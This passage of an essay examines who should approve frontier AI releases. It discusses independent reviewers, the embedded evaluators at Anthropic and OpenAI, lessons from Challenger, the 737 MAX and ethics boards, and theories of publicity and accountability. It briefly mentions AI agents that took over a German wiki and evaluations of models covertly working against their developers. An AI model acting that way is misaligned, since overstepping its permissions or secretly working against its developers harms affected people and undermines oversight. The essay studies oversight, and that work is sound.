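A reviewer needs her own access to the evidence, because if she sees only the results the company chooses to show her, she will miss whatever the company's tests missed. OpenAI said that it had fixed a weakness in the safeguards of GPT-5.5 and that its own tests confirmed this. But the UK's AI Security Institute could not properly test the final version, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026). Despite the institute's expertise, the public still had only OpenAI's word that the fix worked.

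The person who approves a release also needs the authority to stop it, since otherwise the company can overrule her whenever it disagrees. It has to be a power she would use. Rosenbacke and colleagues give the example of FINMA, the Swiss financial regulator, which had worried about Credit Suisse for years and had used many of its powers, but never the strongest, before the bank collapsed over a weekend in 2023.

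An approver's pay and job must not depend on her decision. Enron paid its accountants, Arthur Andersen, millions, Andersen signed off on its books, and both firms collapsed. Rosenbacke and colleagues suggest asking who can fire the supervisor and who pays the supervisor's pension. Staff who object need protection too. Saunders recounts that OpenAI gave departing employees agreements threatening the loss of vested shares worth millions if they criticised the company. OpenAI could have fired a dissenting member of its Safety Advisory Group and then used these terms to press that person into silence. It has since taken steps to undo the agreements, though only after they became public.

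A reviewer also needs enough time. After the Hugging Face break-in, three outside researchers spent a total of six days at OpenAI, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). They had so much material that they gave much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they described as significantly worse than a human researcher's. If reviewers rely on agents that resemble the models under review, those agents may share some of the models' blind spots.

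### Challenger and Columbia

On the evening before the space shuttle Challenger launched in January 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, the company that made its booster rockets, advised against launching below 53°F (12°C). They feared that cold would stiffen the rubber rings sealing the joints between the rockets' sections. Managers at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center challenged the advice, and Thiokol's managers left the conference call to talk among themselves. One of them told the head of engineering to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Thiokol then recommended launching. A seal failed, the shuttle broke apart 73 seconds after lift-off, and all seven of its crew died.

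The presidential commission on the accident, led by William Rogers, found that Thiokol's managers had reversed their position at Marshall's urging and against their engineers' views, to accommodate a major customer. The officials who made the final decision did not know that the engineers still objected. Nobody had thought to invite safety staff to the call, and Marshall's safety staff reported to the part of the organisation responsible for the hardware. The commission recommended a safety office whose head would report directly to NASA's administrator.

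The sociologist Diane Vaughan later gave a different explanation in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996). She argued that engineers and managers had come to treat damage to the seals as normal over several years because the shuttle kept returning safely, and that the managers had not knowingly broken rules to gamble with the crew's lives. If she is right, a separate safety office whose staff had the same training might also have accepted the damage. In the calculation, this would mean that the staff repeated most of the builders' errors.

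NASA set up the safety office, but in February 2003 it lost a second shuttle, Columbia, and its crew of seven. A piece of insulating foam had hit the wing during launch. Engineers asked for images of the damage while the shuttle was in orbit, but managers did not pursue their requests. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board found that engineers had to prove the shuttle was unsafe, when managers should have demanded proof that it was safe. The safety staff also got their funding from the programmes they were supposed to check.

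The board called for an independent technical authority that would set the requirements, have sole power to waive them, and verify that each shuttle was ready to launch. NASA's headquarters would fund it directly, and it would have no responsibility for schedules or costs. These conditions are close to those the error calculation suggests. The board recommended them after an earlier reform had failed, which had changed reporting lines but not who paid.

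### The 737 MAX

America's Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) delegates part of its certification work to employees of the manufacturers. Those at Boeing acted on the FAA's behalf while Boeing paid their salaries. They did some of the certification work on the 737 MAX, whose flight-control software, MCAS, could push the aircraft's nose down because of a faulty reading from a single sensor. Two 737 MAX crashes, in October 2018 and March 2019, killed 346 people.

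The Joint Authorities Technical Review, a panel of aviation regulators from several countries, concluded in 2019 that the FAA had known too little about MCAS to judge independently whether Boeing's plans for certifying it were adequate. In 2020, the House transportation committee criticised the conflicting loyalties of Boeing staff to whom the FAA had delegated certification work. It cited an internal Boeing survey from 2016, in which 39 per cent of respondents said they had perceived undue pressure and 29 per cent said they worried about the consequences of reporting it.

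A committee of experts appointed by the US transportation secretary found in January 2020 that the certification system was effective and that delegation was a valuable part of it. The FAA has delegated work to manufacturers for decades, and aviation has an excellent safety record. So the 737 MAX crashes show that delegation is dangerous when the regulator no longer understands what it has delegated, not that builders can never check their own products. Congress kept delegation in the law it passed in December 2020, but required the FAA to approve the people who do the work and made it an offence to interfere with them.

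### Research ethics boards

Ethics boards provide better evidence about ordinary decisions because researchers have studied what they do when nothing goes wrong. In the United States, most federally funded research on people needs approval from an institutional review board, a committee that includes at least one person from outside the institution. Members may not take part in reviewing their own projects.

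Review boards often disagree about the same project. *Impact of Institutional Review Board Practice Variation on Observational Health Services Research* (Green and colleagues, 2006) describes how boards at 43 hospitals for American veterans handled the same low-risk study. One board exempted it from review, 10 gave it a quick review, 31 required a full one, and one rejected it as too risky. The process took about 4,680 hours of staff time over 19 months.

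In 2009 the Government Accountability Office, which investigates for Congress, invented a medical device company and submitted a study of a fake surgical gel to three private boards. Two rejected it and one approved it. A real company could also have applied to several boards and used the one approval, and AI developers could do the same with private certifiers.

It is much less clear whether the boards protect people. *A Systematic Review of the Empirical Literature Evaluating IRBs* (Abbott and Grady, 2011) found 43 studies of American boards, mostly about their structure, speed and consistency, and concluded that more evidence was needed on how well they protect research subjects. Scandals such as the Tuskegee study, in which government doctors left hundreds of Black men with syphilis untreated for decades, are now rarer. But laws and professional attitudes changed over the same period,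 so it is hard to tell how much the boards contributed.

### What accident inquiries cannot show

Governments investigate disasters far more thoroughly than successes. The shuttle flew 24 times before the Challenger accident and 87 times between Challenger and Columbia without losing a crew, and no presidential commission studied the decisions to launch those flights. Engineers may have objected before some of them and turned out to be wrong. Independent reviewers in other industries may have prevented many accidents that nobody will ever hear about, or blocked many projects that would have been safe.

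The inquiries are therefore good evidence of how a warning can fail to reach the person who decides, but they can't show how often separation prevents accidents. Two shuttle accidents and two crashes of one kind of aircraft are too few to estimate how often the formula fails. Investigators also know the outcome, which makes a warning look clearer than it did at the time.

### OpenAI's joint safety board

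OpenAI and Microsoft, its largest investor, once had a joint Deployment Safety Board to review powerful models before release. In Kevin Roose's New York Times article *OpenAI Insiders Warn of a "Reckless" Race for Dominance* (2024), former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo said that Microsoft had tested a new version of Bing in India in 2022 without waiting for the board's approval. Some employees believed it contained the then-unreleased GPT-4. Microsoft at first denied this, then said that small trials had included results from an early version of the model, and that the board had not reviewed the trials beforehand but approved them later.

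Keach Hagey's biography of Sam Altman, *The Optimist* (2025), adds that OpenAI's directors learned of the India test from an employee, after a long meeting in which Altman had not mentioned it. Hagey also reports that Altman told the directors the joint board had approved three enhancements to GPT-4. Helen Toner, one of the directors, asked for the documents and found that the joint board had approved only one.

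These accounts come largely from people who later fell out with Altman, though Microsoft's revised statement supports the central claim about India. If that claim is right, a partner with its own copy of the model could skip the joint board's approval. A reviewer can't stop a release that she learns about afterwards, so she needs either control over access to the model or a rule that the people who operate it will follow.

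### The November 2023 board crisis

On 17 November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. More than 700 of the company's roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft unless the directors resigned. Within five days the company agreed to reinstate him, and most of the directors who had dismissed him left the board.

People still disagree about the part safety played in Altman's dismissal. Toner said in 2024 that Altman had repeatedly given the board inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. A law firm that reviewed the events for OpenAI concluded that the dismissal resulted from a breakdown in trust, not from concerns about product safety or the pace of development. It also found that Altman's conduct did not require his removal. Saunders blamed both sides, and wrote that he lost trust in the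 old board's ability to govern and in the leadership's good faith.

The directors were not trying to stop a particular release, so the crisis provides little evidence of how they would have judged one. But it shows that the legal power to dismiss the chief executive may not be enough. The board depended on employees who could leave and on an investor that offered to hire them, and many employees hoped to sell shares whose value depended on the company surviving. An outside reviewer who halted an important release could face the same pressure.

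### Saunders's principles

Saunders began thinking about principles for such decisions while OpenAI was drafting its *Preparedness Framework*. He was disturbed that the first draft did not say whether the company would release a model it knew posed a "Critical" level of danger. A senior executive asked him, in effect, whether he couldn't imagine wanting to release one. Saunders and several colleagues argued for a commitment not to release such models unless the company could reduce the risk, and OpenAI adopted it. But the chief executive could still overrule the safety advisers, and it was unclear whether anyone outside the company would have a say.

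His first principle is to seek "as broad and legitimate authority" for a risky decision as circumstances allow. Ideally this would include the public and people in other countries. At the very least, some of those deciding should have no conflict of interest. Secrecy can justify consulting fewer people only if there is a specific threat. A company could also ask about hypothetical cases in advance, without revealing what it has built.

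His second principle is not to impose significant risks on others without overwhelming evidence of a net benefit. He suggests that benefits only 1.1 times the costs would not be enough, because the estimates could easily be wrong, but that 10 times might be. At the higher ratio, the example release, with 0.1 expected deaths and no other costs, would need benefits worth at least one life saved. He would also have independent people review the calculation. He ranks a safety case that scientists widely accept, backed by tests, well above tests alone. He ranks patching a dangerous behaviour without understanding it near the bottom, because nobody then knows how many similar faults remain.

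His other principles mostly concern competition. A company that says it must race should write down when it would stop, check how close its rivals are, and seriously try the alternatives. He also advises against giving power to people or structures that nobody can hold accountable. When employees can no longer uphold their principles, he thinks the safest default is to leave. Leaving protects the employee's conscience but may remove the people most likely to object. Saunders notes that many or all of those who argued against releasing Critical models have since left OpenAI.

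The principles set a high standard for evidence but leave open who makes the final decision. Under them, a company could consult widely, find benefits worth ten times the costs, and still approve its own release.

### Three questions and a record of each decision

Rosenbacke and colleagues ask every developer to answer three questions in public. Who inside the company can refuse a release, and who is accountable for approving one? Who outside checks the decision, and what can they do if they disagree? What happens when AI builds AI faster than anyone can check it? An adequate answer gives a named person, a date, a number that someone else can measure, and a stopping procedure that the company has used or tested, and a company that has never stopped anything should admit it.

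They would also have the company record, before each important decision, who supplied the evidence, who challenged it and what they said, who decided, and whether anyone could still stop or undo the decision. Someone would later add what happened. For the example release, the record would name the tester who estimated the risk at 1 in 10,000, any colleague who thought it was higher, and the executive who went ahead anyway. An outside supervisor would read the full record. The public would get a summary without the names of those who objected, so that junior staff could speak without fear.

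The supervisor would be an independent team inside the company, financed by a pooled fund, with the power to halt three actions: starting a training run above a certain size, releasing a model above a certain capability, and letting autonomous agents operate outside a sandbox. Each company would also publish how long it took to build a model and how long independent reviewers took to check it. If the company starts building the next model before reviewers have resolved serious doubts about the last one, it accumulates what Rosenbacke and colleagues call "review debt".

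A company could start keeping records now, but giving someone the power to stop a release would require a contract and eventually a law. A contract is weakest when the stakes are highest, because the company can withdraw from it or move its work elsewhere. Naming one person to make the decision may also encourage her to choose whatever is easiest to defend. The proposal concedes both points, and three of its four authors disclose that they work on tools for reviewing decisions of this kind.

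### The embedded evaluators

In September 2026 Amodei committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators ongoing, employee-level access, and Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. Six METR staff now have desks and company hardware at Anthropic, and roughly the same access as its own risk assessment teams, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors on 16 November, and by December their terms differed considerably.

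| Evaluator | Task | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Assess risks, incidents and safety practices | No customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Assess whether models could covertly work against their developers | Four months, and OpenAI selects the staff it may speak to |
| METR at OpenAI | Look for misaligned behaviour in the largest reinforcement learning run | One training run at first |
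| Transluce at OpenAI | Examine the quality of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks, and no public results on internal-only models |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | Study the inner workings of models during training | Works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, OpenAI says assessors can see some of the internal resources its researchers use, including source code, training data and monitoring systems. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the projects but thinks they fall well short of Altman's promise. The assessors have no access to the company's internal chat, and none of them will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently fired made similar objections. Mother Jones, whose parent organisation is suing OpenAI, adds that the company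 can often approve the individual members of the assessors' teams.

None of the published terms lets an evaluator stop a release. Evaluators can write reports and now have more freedom to publish them. METR (2026) disclosed that OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve its post on GPT-5.6 Sol, which it evaluated in June. On 20 October, METR published a review (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) of one of Anthropic's risk reports under older terms that gave Anthropic a veto, though the company removed nothing. Under the new terms, Anthropic can't veto METR's findings. It can require narrow redactions, and METR may say publicly that it disagrees with them.

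Redactions can still remove a lot. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic withheld most of the evidence METR had found most informative, though METR could still publish its main conclusion, that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier. That project was separate from the embedded team, but it shows how the interests conflict. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details would have helped others go faster (as quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026)). That is a serious reason, but McCandlish was defending limits on what outsiders could read while also being Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer, one of the two people who approve its releases.

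Paying evaluators is a further difficulty. According to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, METR is funded by donations and takes no fee, but AI companies give it access and free use of their models. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, reports that Anthropic will pay another evaluator, the consulting firm Accenture, although Anthropic says pooled or government funding would be better. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) acknowledges that there is no settled way to fund such work and no standard for what evaluators should see.

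Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) requires evaluators to own no shares in the company and not to depend on it. Amodei has compared them to the supervisors who work inside banks, but banks can't end that supervision, and their supervisors can move from asking questions to giving orders. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not one, because Anthropic could revoke any authority METR has over it and METR's staff have close social ties to the AI companies. *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, which predates the new arrangement, denies that METR had meant to claim it was providing meaningful oversight.

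A damaging report could still delay a release by alarming customers, legislators or the company's own staff, but only if it appeared before the release and the company cared enough about the reaction to wait.

### The case against separation

Separating approvers from builders can lose knowledge, because the people who trained a model know where its tests are weak and an outsider may not think to look there. Suppose a colleague from another department repeats half of the builders' errors, but misses only 10 per cent of unsafe models when she judges afresh. She would miss 55 per cent of the unsafe models that the builders missed, so an outsider who repeats none of their errors does better only if she misses fewer than 55 per cent. An expert with full access should easily manage that, but perhaps not someone who has six weeks and can talk only to staff the company selects. Employee-like access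 is valuable because it lets outsiders learn what insiders know, though a reviewer who works among the builders for years may also come to think like them.

Separating approval from building can also make both sides less careful. Builders may check less thoroughly if they expect the reviewer to catch their mistakes, and the reviewer may assume that they have already done the basic work. Suppose the builders come to miss 40 per cent of unsafe models instead of 20. An independent reviewer who misses 20 per cent of those that reach her still brings the total down to 8 per cent. But if she repeats half of the builders' errors and misses 20 per cent of the rest, 24 per cent of unsafe models get through, more than the 20 per cent that careful builders would have missed with no reviewer. A company can reduce this danger by holding the builders responsible for the faults that the reviewer finds as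 well as those she misses.

Separate approval makes people wait for a new model's benefits, and a slow process could hold back a repair to a dangerous flaw. Ethics boards once spent 19 months on a harmless study. Companies could avoid much of this delay by letting urgent repairs through at once and saving full review for major releases. Reviewers could also start during training instead of waiting until a model is ready to ship. More reviewers would also mean more mistaken vetoes, so it makes sense to give the authority to stop a release to one well-equipped body instead of five weak ones.

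These are reasons to design separation carefully, and they are weaker when a mistake could kill many people and nobody could reverse it. None of them requires taking away the builders' power to refuse. Any worker on a Toyota production line can pull a cord to stop the line, and Toyota still inspects the finished cars.

Being separate from the developer would not, though, give METR's staff any more right than the five executives have to accept a risk for everyone else. This matters less if a contract gives METR only the power to block a release, because blocking a release exposes nobody to a new risk from the model.

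## Whether publicity and accountability can stand in for a mandate

A mandate is permission from the public, given through a body that can act for it. The five executives in the example release have no mandate, and hiring outside evaluators would not give them one. Some philosophers think an organisation without a mandate can still earn the right to make hard decisions for other people by stating its reasons openly and answering for its decisions. They developed this argument most fully for private health insurers. Nobody elected the insurers, but they decide which treatments to pay for, and some patients die sooner as a result. If the argument works for insurers, it might also work for AI companies.

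### Reasons that could survive publication

A decision passes a publicity test if the people who made it could openly state it and their reasons to those affected. Stricter versions require them to actually do so. Immanuel Kant proposed the best-known test in *Perpetual Peace* (1795), writing that an action affecting other people's rights is wrong if its maxim, the principle behind it, is incompatible with publicity. Suppose a large state plans to annex any small state whose land divides its territory. If it announced this principle, the small states would unite against it and the plan would fail. Kant took this as a sign that the plan was unjust.

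Kant's publicity test can show that a principle is wrong but not that it is right, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Publicity* (2005) explains. Powerful actors also pass it more easily. A state strong enough to defeat all its neighbours could announce its plan to do so and still carry it out. An AI company with no serious rival could likewise admit, with little to lose, that it releases whatever it finds profitable.

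The test also seems to condemn harmless secrets, such as the date of a police raid on the mafia, who would leave if the police announced it. The police can pass the test by stating their principle more generally, since they lose nothing by announcing that they keep the dates of raids secret. But Kant gave no rule for how general the principle should be, so a company can do the same. It might not dare to publish the principle "relax the safety limit whenever a rival is ahead", but it could publish "weigh safety against other important considerations", which permits the same decisions.

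The legal philosopher David Luban suggests treating a plan's failure under publicity as a sign of injustice only if people would frustrate the plan at least partly for morally good reasons. Criminals who flee a police raid have no such reasons, but people who protest against a risk to their lives do.

Kant's publicity test does not require anyone to publish anything, because he had an ideal, rational public in mind. Luban thinks the best way to get officials to make policies that could withstand publicity is to make actual publicity more likely. This is sensible advice for AI companies too, because executives who privately ask themselves whether the public would accept their reasons are likely to conclude that it would.

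John Rawls asked for more than publication. He thought people should know the principles of justice they live under and know that others know them too. They should also be able to tell what the principles require and check whether others are complying. He also thought citizens should justify the use of political power only with reasons they can reasonably expect others to accept, whatever their religion or philosophy. Rawls was writing about the basic institutions of a society, but his standards are useful for judging a safety framework. For example, OpenAI's "High" threshold is public, but an outsider cannot easily tell how large an increase in the risk of severe harm counts as significant, or check whether a particular model has reached the threshold.

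### Answering to whom

Publishing reasons is only part of accountability. In 2007 the political scientist Mark Bovens described accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor has to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. A company that publishes a report on its model has given an explanation, and researchers and journalists can judge it. But the company is not accountable to them if it cannot face consequences when their judgement is unfavourable.

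Ruth Grant and Robert Keohane, in *Accountability and Abuses of Power in World Politics* (2005), asked who should hold the powerful to account. Power-holders may answer to the people who entrusted them with power, as a chief executive answers to a board, or to the people their decisions affect. Governments fund and control the World Bank, but a dam it finances may displace villagers who have no say in its decisions. Since 1993, people harmed by the Bank's projects have been able to complain to an Inspection Panel, which can investigate and report to the Bank's directors but cannot stop a project.

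Grant and Keohane list seven ways of holding the powerful to account. The table applies each to an AI company and shows whether someone at risk who is neither a customer nor a shareholder can use it.

| Kind of accountability | Who applies it | Possible consequence | Can an outsider at risk use it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical | Board | Dismissing the chief executive | No |
| Supervisory | A body above the board, such as Anthropic's Trust | Replacing directors | No |
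| Fiscal | Major funders | Withholding money | No |
| Legal | Courts and public prosecutors | Damages, fines or orders | Sometimes, usually after harm |
| Market | Customers and investors | Leaving or selling | No |
| Peer | Other developers and researchers | Refusing to cooperate | No |
| Reputational | Press and public | Criticism | Yes |

The example company could therefore be accountable to many people but barely accountable to the 8 billion it puts at risk, because those people never gave the executives any power to take back.

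### How an insurer may refuse treatment

Norman Daniels, a philosopher, and James Sabin, a psychiatrist, tried to say when a private organisation may make such decisions. *Accountability for Reasonableness as a Framework* traces their answer to a 1997 article about the legitimacy of insurers' limits on health care. No insurer can pay for everything, and people disagree about who should come first. Some would give priority to the sickest patients, while others would let small benefits to many people outweigh a large benefit to one. National commissions in several countries wrote principles for setting these priorities, but a critic cited in Daniels (2000), *Accountability for reasonableness*, said they were too general and unclear to use. Daniels concluded that people could more easily agree on a fair process than on principles.

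Daniels and Sabin (1998), in *The Ethics of Accountability in Managed Care Reform*, think market accountability is inadequate for health insurers because consumer choice is limited. Under market accountability, an insurer tells customers what it covers so that they can choose another plan, and it might then claim that its customers have agreed. This is even less adequate for AI, because switching to another chatbot does not protect anyone from the first one.

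Daniels and Sabin's alternative, accountability for reasonableness, has four conditions. The insurer must publish its decisions and the reasons for them. The reasons must be ones that fair-minded people, who want terms they can justify to each other, would accept as relevant to meeting patients' needs with limited money. People must be able to challenge a decision and have it revised in the light of new arguments or evidence. Finally, some form of regulation must ensure that the insurer meets the other three conditions. *Priority setting in developing countries health care institutions*, a study of a Ugandan hospital, says this regulation can be voluntary or public.

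Suppose an insurer refuses to pay for an expensive cancer drug because it added only two weeks of life in trials. A patient can read this reason, accept that it is relevant, and still appeal because the trials excluded people like her. An insurer that actually refuses in order to please its shareholders fails the second condition, and it also fails the first if it hides that reason.

The insurer can develop its principles case by case, as courts do, without having a complete set before it starts, and the public can learn from the reasons it gives. An AI company could do the same by explaining how each release fits with earlier ones. It also matters who sits on the deciding body. Daniels discusses a study of two committees that dealt with new medical technologies, in which the three lay members of the cancer committee were more effective than the only lay member of the cardiac committee. An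 AI company should therefore not expect a single outsider on its release committee to be very effective.

This is a strong model for legitimate corporate decisions because it was meant for insurers, which are much like AI companies. Insurers are private, may profit from their own decisions, and have to decide matters of life and death on which reasonable people disagree. Requiring a public vote on every drug would be absurd, and requiring one on every AI model may be equally impractical.

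But the comparison is weaker in two respects. First, an insurer and its members share the goal of meeting the members' health needs from a common fund, and this goal determines which reasons are relevant. An AI company and the strangers it endangers have no such fund. The company may consider its position against rivals highly relevant, while a stranger thinks it has nothing to do with her safety. Second, an insurer decides whether to provide a benefit, whereas a release imposes a danger, and people usually need a stronger right to endanger someone than to refuse to help.

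Daniels, too, treats a fair process as only part of the answer. He writes that the legitimacy of limits on care involves "not just who has moral authority to set them, but how they are set". The four conditions mostly concern how limits are set. A fair process also does not guarantee a fair result, since people could follow every step and still accept far too much risk. Rid, in *Justice and procedure*, notes that Daniels relies on process because his theory of justice gives little practical guidance when resources are especially scarce, and asks how the process is supposed to make the decisions fair.

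### Institutions without voters

In *The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions* (2006), the philosopher Allen Buchanan and Keohane asked when an organisation with no electorate, such as the World Trade Organization, has the right to make rules. No world democracy exists to authorise it, but Buchanan and Keohane thought it would be too strict to deny legitimacy to every institution for this reason.

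On their standard, an institution must not persist in violating basic human rights. It must provide benefits that feasible alternatives would not, and it must not betray its own declared goals and procedures. Outsiders must be able to check all this, so the institution must publish reliable information that they can use without unreasonable effort or expense. It must also let them question its goals, its terms of accountability, and how well it meets both.

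Buchanan and Keohane's standard is more demanding than accountability for reasonableness in a way that suits AI. A company may explain very well how it applied its safety framework while refusing to discuss whether the framework is strict enough. Buchanan and Keohane would count that refusal against the company. They would also ask whether another feasible arrangement, such as a regulator, would provide the same benefits with less danger.

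However, they add that an international institution normally needs the continuing consent of democratic states. They do not think this consent is sufficient, but it gives citizens indirect control over the institution. Even the leading standard for institutions without voters therefore includes something close to a mandate. States created the World Trade Organization by treaty and can leave it, but no treaty created OpenAI or Anthropic, and a country that objects to their releases cannot withdraw from the risk.

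### The release of Claude Opus 4.6

Health researchers have tried to find out whether real decision-makers meet the four conditions. *Does accountability for reasonableness work?* describes a tool for auditing England's clinical commissioning groups, which bought health care for their local areas. One can assess an AI release in the same way.

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 on 5 February 2026 with a system card, a document in which a developer reports a model's capabilities, risks and safeguards. Anthropic's policy at the time included a threshold for models that could fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher at the company, and the company concluded that Opus 4.6 had not reached it.

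Anthropic did well at publishing its reasons for the release. It described its tests and results, and admitted that the model did so well on most of the automated tests that they could no longer rule out its having reached the threshold. It relied mainly on a survey of 16 staff, none of whom thought the model could be made to replace an entry-level researcher within three months. Readers can see how thin this evidence is. Even if the 16 had been a random sample, up to about a sixth of the staff could have thought otherwise (at 95 per cent confidence). Anthropic's policy at the time did not require it to say whether the model's benefits justified its risks, though version 3.0 added this requirement later that month.

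The condition is only partly met, because the company's reasons were relevant but still needed adequate evidence. A model that can automate AI research could speed up the arrival of more dangerous models, so fair-minded people would agree that the company should ask whether its model can do this. They could still object that everyone surveyed worked for Anthropic, and METR's later review found the company's evidence inadequate.

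The release fails the condition on appeals. The policy left the decision to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, and gave nobody outside the company a right to have them reconsider it. METR's review came after the release and could not change it. Anthropic lets users appeal if it closes their accounts, but people endangered by the model have no procedure for challenging the company.

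SB 53 makes a large developer's published framework partly enforceable. California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation, which is a small sum for such a company but makes the framework more than a voluntary promise. The developer can also change the framework, provided it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days, and Anthropic replaced its policy less than three weeks after releasing the model. California can hold the company to its current framework, but that framework does not have to include an appeal.

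Anthropic could correct some of these failings without a new law. It could survey outside researchers as well as staff, publish its intended decision before a release, and agree to reconsider if an independent panel found a serious error. A binding promise to obey the panel would be harder to make, because the company would need to give someone else the power to enforce it.

### Appeals after a release

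An insurer that wrongly refuses a treatment can often correct the mistake by paying for it. American law requires most private health plans to let patients take certain refusals to an independent reviewer, whose decision binds the plan. In urgent cases the reviewer must decide within 72 hours. Even private insurers, for whom Daniels and Sabin developed their theory, therefore rely on a legislature to make appeals effective.

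After an AI release, the value of an appeal depends on how quickly it succeeds and whether the company still controls the model. Suppose the example accident is equally likely on any day of the year and the company runs the model only on its own servers. If a panel orders the company to withdraw the model after 90 days, people have faced about a quarter of the year's risk, or 1 in 40,000. If the order comes after 30 days, people have faced about 1 in 120,000. But if the model's parameters are already public, the order removes hardly any of the risk.

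Withdrawal may also come too late, after the model has helped someone design a weapon or steal a hospital's records, and taking it offline would not undo either. The company can learn from the mistake and make a better decision next time, but that does not help the people already harmed.

When a release could cause irreversible harm, a meaningful appeal has to come before it. American agencies usually publish a proposed regulation and consider comments before making it final. A company could publish its proposed decision a few weeks in advance and delay the release if independent reviewers accepted a serious objection. People could also challenge the framework when no model is waiting for approval. A dispute over whether a 1 in 10,000 risk is too high need not delay a release if it takes place a year before a model with that risk exists.

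An early appeal needs limits, because thousands of people might object to every release and a company could use the procedure to slow a competitor down. Reviewers could group similar objections and dismiss those that raise nothing new. They would then be deciding which public concerns deserve an answer, so they should publish their reasons as well.

### What a company may keep secret

Openness can be dangerous. If a company published a prompt that makes its model explain how to build a weapon, the report would help the people it is meant to guard against. *Democratic Authority and State Secrecy* revisits the political theorist Dennis Thompson's argument that a democracy may keep some policies secret if the decision to allow such secrets is itself public. Citizens should be able to debate which kinds of information officials may withhold, even if they never see the information.

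American agencies sometimes refuse to confirm or deny that a document exists. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that a rule permitting this can pass Kant's publicity test if the public has discussed the acceptable grounds for refusal and there are procedural checks. AI companies often meet neither condition. OpenAI decided not to disclose that its agents had taken over a German wiki, and nobody outside the company had to agree that the incident was too minor to report.

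Lazar thinks secrecy changes who should receive an explanation but does not remove the duty to give one. An army should not explain its use of AI to the enemy, but it should explain it in a secure setting to the elected representatives who oversee the army. The table shows how a developer might apply this to a release.

| Information | Reason to withhold it | Who should see it instead |
|---|---|---|
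| Prompts that defeat the safeguards | Criminals could copy them | Government testers and outside evaluators |
| Weapons instructions produced in tests | They could help an attacker | Specialists with security clearance |
| How the company protects the model's parameters | It could help a thief | Security auditors and government testers |
| Research methods that rivals could use | They could speed up the race | Evaluators and legislators' technical staff |
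| Names of employees who objected | Fear could silence them | An independent supervisor |

None of these reasons justifies hiding the company's estimate of the risk, the limit it applied, or the disagreement among experts. The figure 1 in 10,000 is almost useless to a criminal. If the company hides it because people would reasonably refuse to accept such a risk, the secrecy fails Luban's version of the test.

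Some secrecy can also be temporary. A company can describe a flaw in its safeguards after fixing it, and until then it can mark each redaction so that readers know something is missing. Evaluators who see the full text should be free to say whether the missing parts would change a reader's conclusion.

Confidential discussion has a separate justification. Ellen Meade and David Stasavage found that publishing the minutes of central bank meetings can discourage expert advisers from disagreeing, because they worry about their careers. Safety staff could become similarly cautious if the public could read everything they said. This is a good reason to keep their discussions private while they are deciding, but it doesn't justify hiding the final decision or the main objections to it, which a company can publish without names, as Rosenbacke and colleagues propose for their decision records.

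A developer that wants to follow Lazar's advice still has to find suitable representatives. It could brief a committee of the US Congress, but most of the people at risk live elsewhere. It could brief government institutes in several countries, though each extra reader makes a leak more likely. The most dangerous details should therefore go only to people who need them to check the developer's claims.

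### Information without power

Suppose a company meets every standard of openness and publishes a clear report explaining why it accepted a 1 in 10,000 chance of killing 1,000 people. A teacher in Kenya reads the report and disagrees. She understands the decision but has no more control over it than before. Abiri makes the same point when he distinguishes transparency from democratic authorisation.

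Lazar thinks authority depends partly on people being able to know about it, and wants an explanation to show who made a decision, who authorised them to make it, and so on back to the people. In the example release, the chain of authorisation would run from the executives to the board to the shareholders and stop there, so a full explanation would make the missing mandate from the people easier to see.

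Defenders of openness can answer that information does give people some power. John Stuart Mill thought that merely having to account for one's conduct was a strong reason to act in a way one could decently defend. The political theorist Jon Elster describes a "civilizing force of hypocrisy", by which speakers who appeal to the common good because an audience is watching may feel bound to stay consistent, and may even come to believe what they say.

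The evidence that publicity and accountability can stand in for a mandate is mixed. Daniel Naurin found that industry lobbyists in the European Union tended to appeal more to their own interests in public than behind closed doors. Anthropic dropped its public promise to contain its own models' risks whatever its rivals did. Because the promise was public, the company had to explain why, and critics could compare the new policy with the old one. Openness made the change harder for the company, but the company still decided whether to make it.

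Another reply is that elected governments often fail to meet these four conditions too. The leaders who passed the Affordable Care Act, the 2010 American health reform, bargained privately with drug companies and hospitals and offered favours for particular votes. The US government has not published its framework for frontier models. If governments may decide without meeting the conditions, it seems unfair to reject a company that meets all four.

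This is a good reason to demand more openness from governments, but it does not help the company much. Most people think Congress had the right to pass the Affordable Care Act even though the process was not especially open or reasonable. If they are correct, Congress's right to decide came from something else, most obviously elections, and the company has nothing similar. A government that behaves badly may misuse or eventually lose its mandate, but that does not give the mandate to a private firm.

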